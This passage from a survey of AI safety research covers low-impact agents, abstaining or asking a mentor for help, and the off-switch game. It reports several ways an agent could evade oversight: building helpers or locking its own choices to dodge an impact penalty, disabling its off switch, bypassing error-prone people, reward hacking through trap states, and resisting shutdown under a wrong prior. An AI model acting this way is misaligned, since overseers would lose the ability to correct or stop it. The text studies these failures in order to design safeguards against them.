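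The weight λ also changes after each step, by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe step, α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.15 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.085 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel when 15% of steps are violations. Overman and Bayati prove that if the baseline action is always safe and the agent learns of each violation, the long-run violation rate can't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

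They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures annotated for harm, deception and other misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one of the games for 100 steps in each of ten runs, with five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. Without a penalty, the violation rate was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5%, the violation rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5, not much better than the 35.0 for always taking the baseline action. In a second test, a coding agent had hidden instructions to misbehave. Weaker overseers also kept its violations close to the target rates, but it solved fewer problems.

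This is only partly a test of AUP, because the overseers were told to look for particular kinds of misconduct and the baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations. AUP was meant to work without such information. The method also allows a fixed rate of violations and becomes more cautious only after one occurs, so Overman and Bayati advise against relying on it for extremely rare catastrophes.

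*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world, by comparing what the agent expects to be achievable before and after an action. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify violating any of the other four. Nayebi proves that the design works under stated assumptions, including for agents that create other agents, but doesn't test it on a large system.

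### The cost to useful work

Any penalty on change also discourages changes that people want. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, and the agent scored 1 − λ for finishing, where λ is the penalty's weight. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough penalty weight stopped moving.

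Krakovna and colleagues argue that a penalty is still better than a ban on irreversible actions. A ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible, whereas a large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh a penalty. They add that penalizing gains in ability, which helped in the off-switch test, also makes desirable changes harder for the agent to bring about. Arbital suggests a related problem for larger goals, since an impact measure may count reaching a good long-term future as high impact if that future would be very different from the present.

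*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured this drawback in an experiment with a penalty on one known kind of harm. Its language-model agents do favours for one another, some of which damage the work of an absent team. Among the favours set up as traps, the penalty reduced the share that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. With the penalty, the agents also granted 70.5% of requests, down from 77.5%. Telling the agents what their earlier actions had broken seemed instead to help them find safer ways to do the favours.

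AUP may also protect the wrong abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the options AUP preserves are the agent's own. A robot that can climb stairs might leave a heavy crate on a wheelchair ramp without changing anything it could achieve itself. The paper instead proposes ruling out unacceptable effects on the people concerned before the agent pursues its task. This addresses the objection, but it requires designers to specify which effects are unacceptable, something AUP was meant to avoid.

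### A helper that acts without the penalty

Stuart Armstrong, who had argued that satisficers might turn themselves into maximizers, found a way for an agent to evade the penalty by building a helper. Suppose the delivery robot builds a second robot with two instructions:

1. If the builder starts pursuing one of its auxiliary goals, dismantle yourself.
2. Otherwise, do the builder's task by any means.

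To calculate Qᵢ for building the helper, the agent assumes that it will pursue goal *i* from then on. In that case the helper would dismantle itself, and the agent could achieve as much as if it had done nothing. So Qᵢ(build) = Qᵢ(∅) for every auxiliary goal, and the penalty is zero. But the agent never pursues those goals. It stands still, which also incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the helper does the task without any limit.

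Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted restricts the helper more. In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot earns a reward at a blue button and incurs a penalty if it becomes more able to press a red one. It starts 8 steps from the red button and has to take a 28-step route to stay at least that far away. A helper built by the robot can walk past the red button and reach the blue one in 9 steps. As long as the robot can't steer the helper, this doesn't make the robot any more able to press the red button. The robot therefore gets its reward sooner by building the helper if that takes fewer than 19 steps. The helper still can't press the red button without causing a penalty, but it can now get close enough to press it.

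To include the helper's abilities in the penalty, designers would first have to define a helper. Armstrong notes that the robot could instead roll a boulder past the red button. A boulder can't choose where it rolls, so it makes little sense to ask what it could have achieved by turning.

One reply is that building the helper might itself incur a penalty, since a half-finished machine could be useful for many auxiliary goals. Armstrong accepts that this is the most debatable part of the argument. The proposed workaround is to write the restrictive program first and attach the legs last, so that the builder never has a general-purpose machine to use.

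Turner replied with a different penalty, which replaces the auxiliary goals with the task itself and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to earn its task reward. A helper that makes the task easier should then increase the penalty. In the off-switch test, an agent with this penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas one-step AUP did so for any λ up to 1. But the new penalty no longer protects against ordinary side effects, because breaking a vase may not affect the task at all.

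The revised penalty also has a loophole. The agent can program the helper to hold the agent back for one step if construction finishes on time, but not if it finishes a step late. Continuing to build is then worth the same as pausing at every stage, so building incurs no penalty. Turner agreed that this problem remained.

Armstrong's more general point is that an agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future choices. The robot in the button example could do this without a helper, by locking its legs so it can't turn and then walking straight past the red button. The gridworld agents had no way to do this, so their good results aren't evidence against his argument, which applies to agents that can write programs and predict precisely how their actions will change the penalty.

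### Why the agent shouldn't minimize impact as hard as it can

An AUP agent still maximizes its score, so it has a reason to look for plans like these. Suppose the delivery robot could send a helper through the paint store with a measured penalty of zero. That plan would score 1.0, while the detour scores 0.875. Designers who worry more about impact would raise the weight λ, but this would increase the agent's gain from evading the measure. With λ = 10, the detour scores 0.4 and the helper plan still scores 1.0.

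Ordinary errors in the measure cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true impact of 5, and the measure has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the lowest measured impact will appear to have an impact of about 1.8. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, because the agent selects the plans whose impact the measure underestimates most.

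Such errors are one reason Arbital advises combining low impact with mild optimization. Designers should still try to make the measure safe under unlimited optimization, but plan the rest of the system as if they had failed.

In the delivery example, the robot could accept any plan with a penalty below 0.1. The detour would pass, and the robot would have no reason to reduce its measured impact further. But the helper would pass too. The robot would therefore also need a way of choosing among acceptable plans that makes unusual ones unlikely, such as sampling from ordinary behaviour, as a quantilizer does.

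## Abstaining and asking for help when the objective may not apply

Quantilizers and conservative agents always pick an action themselves, however cautiously. An agent can also abstain by doing nothing, stopping, or handing the decision to a mentor (a trusted person or policy), but the hard part is deciding when to do so.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose that acting gains 1 if the agent's judgement is right and loses L if it is wrong, while abstaining gives 0. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting has an expected value of

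*p* − (1 − *p*)L,

which is positive when *p* > L/(1 + L). If a mistake costs as much as a success gains, the agent should act whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a mistake costs 99 times as much, it should act only when *p* is above 0.99.

The rule fails if *p* is unreliable. Suppose L is 99 and the agent acts whenever it is 99.5% confident, but it is right in only 95% of those cases. It expects to gain 0.995 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.5 per decision, but on average it loses 4. Overestimates like this are likely because the optimizer's curse applies to probabilities too. The actions that meet a high threshold will include many whose chance of success the agent has overestimated.

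*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) examines how an agent should use predictions of different quality. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that things predicted with 99% confidence happen 99% of the time. An agent that has calibrated forecasts and cares about its average result should act as if the forecasts were correct. A prediction set, which gives less information, is a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one in, say, 95% of cases. If a cautious agent has only a prediction set, its best rule is to choose the action with the best worst case within the set. For example, if a scan can't distinguish a harmless cyst from a tumour, the doctor orders a biopsy.

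Both guarantees hold on average over cases like the ones used to check the predictions. They may not hold in a new kind of situation, where a proxy objective is also most likely to fail.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that applies worst-case reasoning to entire theories of how the world works. A world-model predicts what the agent will observe, and what reward it will receive, after any series of actions. The agent starts with a list of world-models, gives each a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

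1. It goes down the list from the most heavily weighted model until the combined weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1.
2. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It finds the plan for which this value is highest.
4. It either follows that plan or lets the mentor choose the next action.

To decide whether to follow the plan or ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It asks for help if the mentor would beat the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

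Suppose an agent has two world-models with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and an action would yield +10 under the first and −50 under the second. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4, so a maximizer acts. An agent using the threshold rule also acts, because a mistake loses five times what a success gains, which puts the threshold at 5/6, and 0.9 is above that. A pessimist with β = 0.95 includes both models, values the action at −50 and asks for help. But a pessimist with β = 0.8 considers only the first model and acts, because the second model counts only if β is at least 0.9.

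To apply the exact rule, we have to rescale the payoffs so that −50 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1. If the action is the agent's only option, its worst-case value is 0 and the agent always asks. Doing nothing is worth 0 on the original scale and about 0.83 on the new one. If the agent has that option too, the mentor could improve on it by at most 0.17, so the agent will usually do nothing. If the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks at most about 8% of the time.

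Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help falls to 0. This requires the agent's lists to include the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy, and real rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The result gives no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as a new kind of accident. Let *w* be the weight that the agent initially gives to the true world-model. Consider a variant of that model in which everything is the same until the event happens, after which all rewards are 0. Let *c* be the variant's initial weight divided by *w*. Then, with a probability of at least

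1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*),

the agent will never be the first to cause the event. Either the mentor causes it or it never happens.

In the proof, the true model and its variant make identical predictions until the event happens, so no evidence before then can lower the variant's weight relative to the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the variant stays among the models the agent considers. An action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

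The designers don't have to think of the accident in advance, but their list of models must be rich enough to include the variant, so a program within the list's computing limits must be able to recognize the event. They may also need a β extremely close to 1. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because the true model would gain weight.

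The theorem also applies to good events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of accident would also avoid being the first to cure a disease, unless the mentor took the decisive step. If a new event is unavoidable, such as the arrival of the year 2040, every plan has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent asks the mentor for help.

The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar situations. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only ½. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is.

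Because world-models also predict rewards, the agent can be uncertain about its objective as well as about the rest of the world. In one model, the reward might be whatever number somebody types on a certain keyboard, and in another, it might be how satisfied the operators are. If nobody has ever tampered with the keyboard, the agent's experience fits both models. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models assigns seizing the keyboard no more value than it has under the second model, and the operators would presumably be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument, and it works only if β is high enough for the agent to consider the second model.

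The agent is also impossible to run unless its list of world-models is very simple. Any practical version would be an approximation, and the theorems might not hold for it.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of world-models with a measure of how similar two situations are. In each of T rounds, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, so even a 0.1% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

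The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. As T increases, it should become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

This is impossible in general. The proof divides situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but over enough rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

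Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, local generalization, is that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. For example, if the mentor brakes for an obstacle 20 metres away, braking is probably also right at 19.9 metres.

The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One sufficient condition is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. Rules of the form "stop if the temperature is above *x*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule stops at 50 degrees and continues at 60. The situations must then also be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly. This randomness isn't needed if the class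 has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. Before taking an action recommended by its chosen policy, it checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation. If not, it queries the mentor. Learning from the mentor makes mistakes rare, and checking for similarity limits how bad each one can be.

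Let *n* be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over *T* rounds the difference between the mentor's safety and the agent's shrinks like T^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). Over a million rounds with *n* = 1, the difference is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With *n* = 10, the difference is 0.52 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions, so it still needs help in most rounds.

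*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions determine the situations they face later. It gives the example of a choice between two actions, one leading permanently to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell". If nothing distinguishes the two in advance, an agent can't learn which is which by trial and error, because it gets only one trial, but it can ask a mentor who knows.

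The researchers measure success by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent stuck in Hell therefore gets no credit for doing as well as possible there. Over T rounds, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow like T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), so both approach 0 per round as T increases. For a million rounds, the formula gives about 32,000 questions when *n* = 1 and 530,000 when *n* = 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected in advance could reduce these numbers considerably.

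They also acknowledge that the algorithm has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. A self-driving car might treat a plastic bag and a rock as similar because they look alike to its camera, and so fail to ask for help when it should.

### Learning without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has no mentor and can only follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always yields a reward of 0, while following the policy yields at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in one reference situation and that the policy's reward changes only gradually as situations become less similar to that one.

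If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that tries the policy once regardless of the situation can have an infinite expected loss. If all situations are very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee good results, because an agent that abstains learns nothing about what the policy would have done, and trying the policy is too dangerous.

Their algorithm abstains in any situation farther than about ln T from the reference point, which is 13.8 units for a million rounds. It divides the space within that distance into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. The agent still makes mistakes, but the distance limits how much harm each one can do. The agent also gives up any gains it could have made farther out. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches 0,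 but slowly if unfamiliar situations are common or situations have many dimensions.

### Recognizing that an objective is out of its range

An agent can also consider what its objective was designed for. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that designers write as evidence about what they want, which the agent should interpret in light of the situations the designers had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that designers are likely to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true objective. The agent can then use Bayes' rule to work out which true objectives would have made its proxy a sensible choice.

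An agent can learn little from its proxy about anything that didn't vary during training. Suppose the friends tested the assistant that books dinners by rating, but only in their own neighbourhood, where every restaurant is a few minutes away. Ratings would have worked well there whether or not the friends mind travelling. If the assistant then has to book a dinner in the countryside, it should be unsure how much travel matters to them.

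Suppose that V is the quality of the food minus *k* points per hour of travel, and that *k* is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. One restaurant has food worth 8 and is three hours away, so its value is 8, 5 or 2. Another has food worth 4 and is next door, so its value is always 4. An agent that maximizes the average value would book the distant restaurant, which averages 5, but an agent that maximizes the worst-case value would book the one next door. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways of being cautious, including maximizing the worst-case reward and comparing each option with a familiar reference point.

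The inference works only if travel time is among the features the assistant considers. Otherwise, every candidate objective ignores travel, and the assistant has no uncertainty about it to act on. The inference also assumes that the designers chose their proxy fairly well for the training environment, which they may not have done. When the inference leaves an agent unsure what people want, that uncertainty can also give the agent a reason to let them switch it off, which is the subject of the off-switch game.

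A conservative classifier labels a new example only if it resembles the training data, and otherwise abstains. This requires no theory of what the designers wanted. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of smiling and frowning people should not label a microscopic pattern of molecules shaped like a smiling face. Designers could let an agent pursue its objective only in situations that such a classifier accepts. But if the agent can search for situations the classifier wrongly accepts, it can exploit the classifier like any other proxy.

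### Discounting uncertain rewards

Abstention can also be a matter of degree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests an agent that reduces the value of an action when it is unsure of the reward. The agent scores each action as

*m*/(1 + λ(*s* + *h*)/2).

Here *m* is the average of five separately learned estimates of the action's value, and *s* is their standard deviation. *h* is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated people assign, and λ sets the strength of the discount. For λ = 2, an action with an estimated value of 8 and *s* = *h* = 3 scores 8/7, or about 1.1, so the agent would choose an action that is certainly worth 2 instead.

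In one test, the agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, three of which were traps that gave a reward but were harmful by the true objective. An agent trained by a standard method visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average in the last 100 episodes. The discounting agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. Its mean reward was also lower, at 1.23 compared with 165.87, but the standard agent's reward came largely from the traps. Three existing methods for making learning more conservative didn't reduce the number of visits.

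The true return is a better measure of success. In a separate comparison, it averaged −19.8 for the standard agent and −4.0 for the discounting agent, which is a large improvement but still negative. Singha also reports that the average gap between observed and true returns fell from 77.6 to 3.2. However, the discounting agent's average returns were 9.1 observed and −4.0 true, which imply a gap of at least 13.

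Estimating the uncertainty without discounting for it had little effect. The standard agent made 16.2 trap visits, and an agent that only calculated both kinds of uncertainty made 13.5. Discounting for disagreement among the agent's own estimates reduced the number of visits to 4, discounting for disagreement among the simulated people reduced it to 9, and discounting for both reduced it to close to 0.

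The simulated people were designed to disagree about the traps, which made the traps easier to detect than they might be in practice. One judged the traps accurately, one found them moderately attractive, and one gave erratic ratings, as a tired person might. If real people shared a misconception about a trap, their agreement would make its reward look reliable.

The formula moves uncertain values toward 0, which is cautious only when those values are positive. If the agent expects an action to be harmful, uncertainty makes the action's score less negative. Suppose λ = 2 and an action has an estimated value of −10, with *s* = *h* = 2. Its score is −10/5 = −2, so the agent would prefer it to an action with a certain value of −3. Singha proves that greater uncertainty lowers the score only for actions with a positive estimated value.

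### When stopping or asking does harm

So far, abstaining has cost nothing. This is often true before a task begins, but it may not be true halfway through. If stopping costs S, the agent should act when *p* − (1 − *p*)L > −S, or

*p* > (L − S)/(1 + L).

With L = 99, the threshold is 0.99 if stopping causes no loss and 0.49 if it causes a loss of 50. A surgical robot that is 60% sure of its next step shouldn't begin an operation, but if it has already opened the patient up and nobody can take over, it should probably continue.

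Before starting a task, an agent has to consider whether it might need to stop midway. Suppose that finishing the task gains 1, but there is a 5% chance of having to stop midway, which loses 50. Starting has an expected value of 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, so the agent should abstain or ask for help before starting. Liaw and Plaut's guarantees don't cover this problem, because in their model abstaining always yields 0.

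Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour inaction either. Suppose that intervening leads to a certain loss of 5, while doing nothing leads to a loss of 0 under a model with weight 0.9 and 40 under a model with weight 0.1. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 4, so an expected-value maximizer does nothing. A pessimist that considers both models intervenes, because its worst case is then a loss of 5 instead of 40. A far-fetched model in which inaction leads to disaster could push such an agent into drastic measures, unless it also considers a model in which those measures are just as disastrous.

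Asking a mentor avoids some of these problems, but the mentor has to be very reliable when the stakes are high. With L = 99, following a mentor who is right 99.5% of the time has an expected value of 0.5. If the mentor is right 98% of the time, the expected value is −1, so the agent would do better to abstain. The mentor also has to stay reliable over many questions. A mentor who answers 100,000 questions and errs once in a thousand will make 100 mistakes.

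Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor with a fixed policy, which rules out fatigue, and their guarantees only compare the agent with that mentor. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all in applications where no mentor is almost always safe. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to change over time, but if its performance declines, the agent is only guaranteed to match the worse performance. Kosoy had proved a stronger result in 2019 for a simpler setting with finitely many states and hypotheses. In that setting, the agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

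Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize a dangerous series of actions that they would never have carried out themselves. For example, a complicated plan for moving money between accounts might look harmless to a supervisor who could never have devised it. This is a reason to have mentors choose actions themselves instead of approving the agent's plans.

An agent can be so pessimistic that it is useless. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good. Too much pessimism is also hard to correct from experience, because an agent that abstains doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted. Cohen and Hutter's agent learns this by watching what happens when the mentor acts, and Liaw and Plaut's agent learns it by risking limited losses in fairly familiar situations.

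## Deferring to people under uncertainty about the objective

A pessimistic agent with a mentor asks for help because its designers gave it a rule for when to ask. Stuart Russell and other researchers have argued that an agent could also have its own reason to defer. If the agent is trying to give people what they want, and they know better than it does what that is, a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the agent is about to do something they don't want, so it should not interfere.

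### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a simple game. An agent tries to produce as much value as possible for a person, but it doesn't know exactly what the person values. It is considering some action and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
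- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the person knows the action's value and never makes mistakes, they will allow it when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the agent does best by deferring.

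The same holds whatever the agent believes. Deferring to a faultless person yields the action's value when that value is positive and 0 when it is negative. Neither acting nor switching off ever does better, and both do worse in expectation if the agent thinks the value could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

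The argument depends on the person's choice being related to the action's value. If a coin toss decided whether the agent shut down, waiting would be worth only half of 4, and the agent would rather disable the switch. The argument also depends on the agent being uncertain. An agent that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking, and loses something if the person might wrongly refuse. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach the same conclusion in a version where the agent learns what the person likes from comparisons, such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter.

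Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty about its objective matches the evidence it has. If designers make it more uncertain than that, it has a stronger reason to defer to people but becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose that the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

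0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

This exceeds 4, the value of acting at once, only if e is below one third. If the person errs more often than that, the agent acts at once instead of deferring to them.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that works for any beliefs and allows the two kinds of error to have different rates. A person whose only error is approving bad actions never gives the agent a reason to bypass them, because at worst they approve everything, which is the same as letting the agent act. Wrong refusals do undermine deference. If they are the person's only mistakes and occur at rate e, deferring is worth 8 − 8e, and the agent stops deferring once e reaches one half.

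People may also be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person approve an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person approves the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time, so deferring is worth about 7.0. With β = 20, the approval rates are 62% and 27%, and deferring is worth about 3.9, so the agent acts on its own. This can be the right decision. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

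However, the agent tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident. If its probability that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.98, it defers only to someone who errs less than 3.9% of the time. At 0.999, the limit is 0.2%. An agent that keeps learning what people want will therefore defer to fewer and fewer of them.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small chance of a misleading answer is enough to make an assistant act without asking. The assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Alice has a 90% chance of liking the hotel, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If her answer misleads the assistant with probability ε, deferring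 is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Her answer could mislead the assistant because of a bad connection, or because she is deceiving the assistant or herself.

If ε is 2% and the assistant hears a refusal, it puts the chance that Alice dislikes the hotel at 84%. If it is free to choose, it still books the hotel, because she would lose only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gain 45 if she likes it, so the expected value is about 2.8. Committing to obey her answer can therefore hurt the assistant, even though hearing it can't. Neth distinguishes between wanting to learn from people and deferring to them for this reason.

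Some agents wouldn't even want to learn. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer to avoid evidence, since evidence can be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent could hardly be certain of always doing it.

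### When the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent learns a person's objective by interacting with them. Researchers now often call such settings assistance games. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the designers make a mistake in the agent's model of what the person might value.

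In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has and gives the agent orders. In 90% of cases, the agent has the correct reward function and can learn from those orders. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because every value it considers possible for that action is higher than 1. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which reduces the average result by 2.5, more than they can gain in the remaining cases.

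Adding an off switch doesn't help by itself, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. The person then gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works properly and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can avoid situations in which the person can press the switch, the person can again lose 50.

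Two further repairs failed. When Carey gave the agent a large reward for shutting down, even the agent with the correct reward function shut itself down and did nothing useful. The other repair made the agent indifferent to shutdown by compensating it for whatever it would lose. This worked if avoiding the switch left the agent slightly worse off, but not if it left the agent slightly better off, for instance because the agent could use the switch's parts for something else. Nayebi later proved a broader result about agents that can switch themselves off, take catastrophic actions or replace their own reward with a much higher constant. No single reward function can make such an agent meet all of the usual criteria for corrigibility in every environment of this kind, so Nayebi's design ranks several separate objectives.

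A wrong prior belief can remove deference in the same way as a sign error. In the earlier example, the action is worth +10 or −20. If the person errs 1% of the time, an agent that starts out 80% sure the action is good will be only about 4% sure after a refusal. If a badly chosen prior makes the agent 99.99% sure, it will still be 99% sure after the refusal and will conclude that the person almost certainly made a mistake. If the prior assigns zero probability to the action being bad, no number of refusals will change the agent's belief.

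In one proposal that Carey discusses, the agent checks its model before relying on it by obeying every order for a while and testing whether the model predicts the orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. This check can fail if the agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and takes the bad one whenever it means to take either. The person keeps ordering the good action, and the agent counts its prediction as correct each time. After the trial period, it takes the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, it will never shut down.

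*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this loss of deference is desirable or a flaw. An agent that disobeys mistaken orders may serve people better than one that obeys every order. Carey answers that people need an off switch most when everything else has gone wrong, so it should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, not on the designers having written the whole prior and reward function correctly. Neth similarly argues that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's objective correctly, but if people's signals can mislead, the designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which may be just as hard.

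### What each side knows

An agent may bypass people even if they never make mistakes and its model is correct. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an agent that has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and neither side can tell the other what it knows. Running the code has these values:

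| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The average value is −1 on version 1.0, so they refuse, and +2 on version 2.0, so they approve. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person would agree that this policy is better, but under it the agent sometimes acts without giving them a chance to stop it.

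An agent can always defer to a person without losing value if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or the agent less, makes the agent defer less often, the opposite of what one would naturally expect. A limited amount of communication can have the same effect. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that, under four conditions, an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

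The original game also lasts for only one decision. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), an agent has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one of them and the person tells it to shut down. The agent correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left in which the other might be good. So instead of staying shut down, it idles for the rest of the round and then proposes the other action. The problem disappears if the person can also answer "wait", because an order to shut down then implies that the agent has nothing better to offer. The problem returns if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, and such mistakes are more likely when they have to evaluate long plans.

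The person could avoid such errors by judging one small step at a time, but then the agent has to ask constantly. In the example with values of +10 and −20, asking a faultless person improves the result by 4, so the agent stops asking if interrupting the person lowers it by more than 4. People would probably want a household robot to stop asking in such cases, since it shouldn't request permission to pick up each mug. Freedman and Gleave also note that their disobedient agents mostly paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan people had just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

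### Fully updated deference

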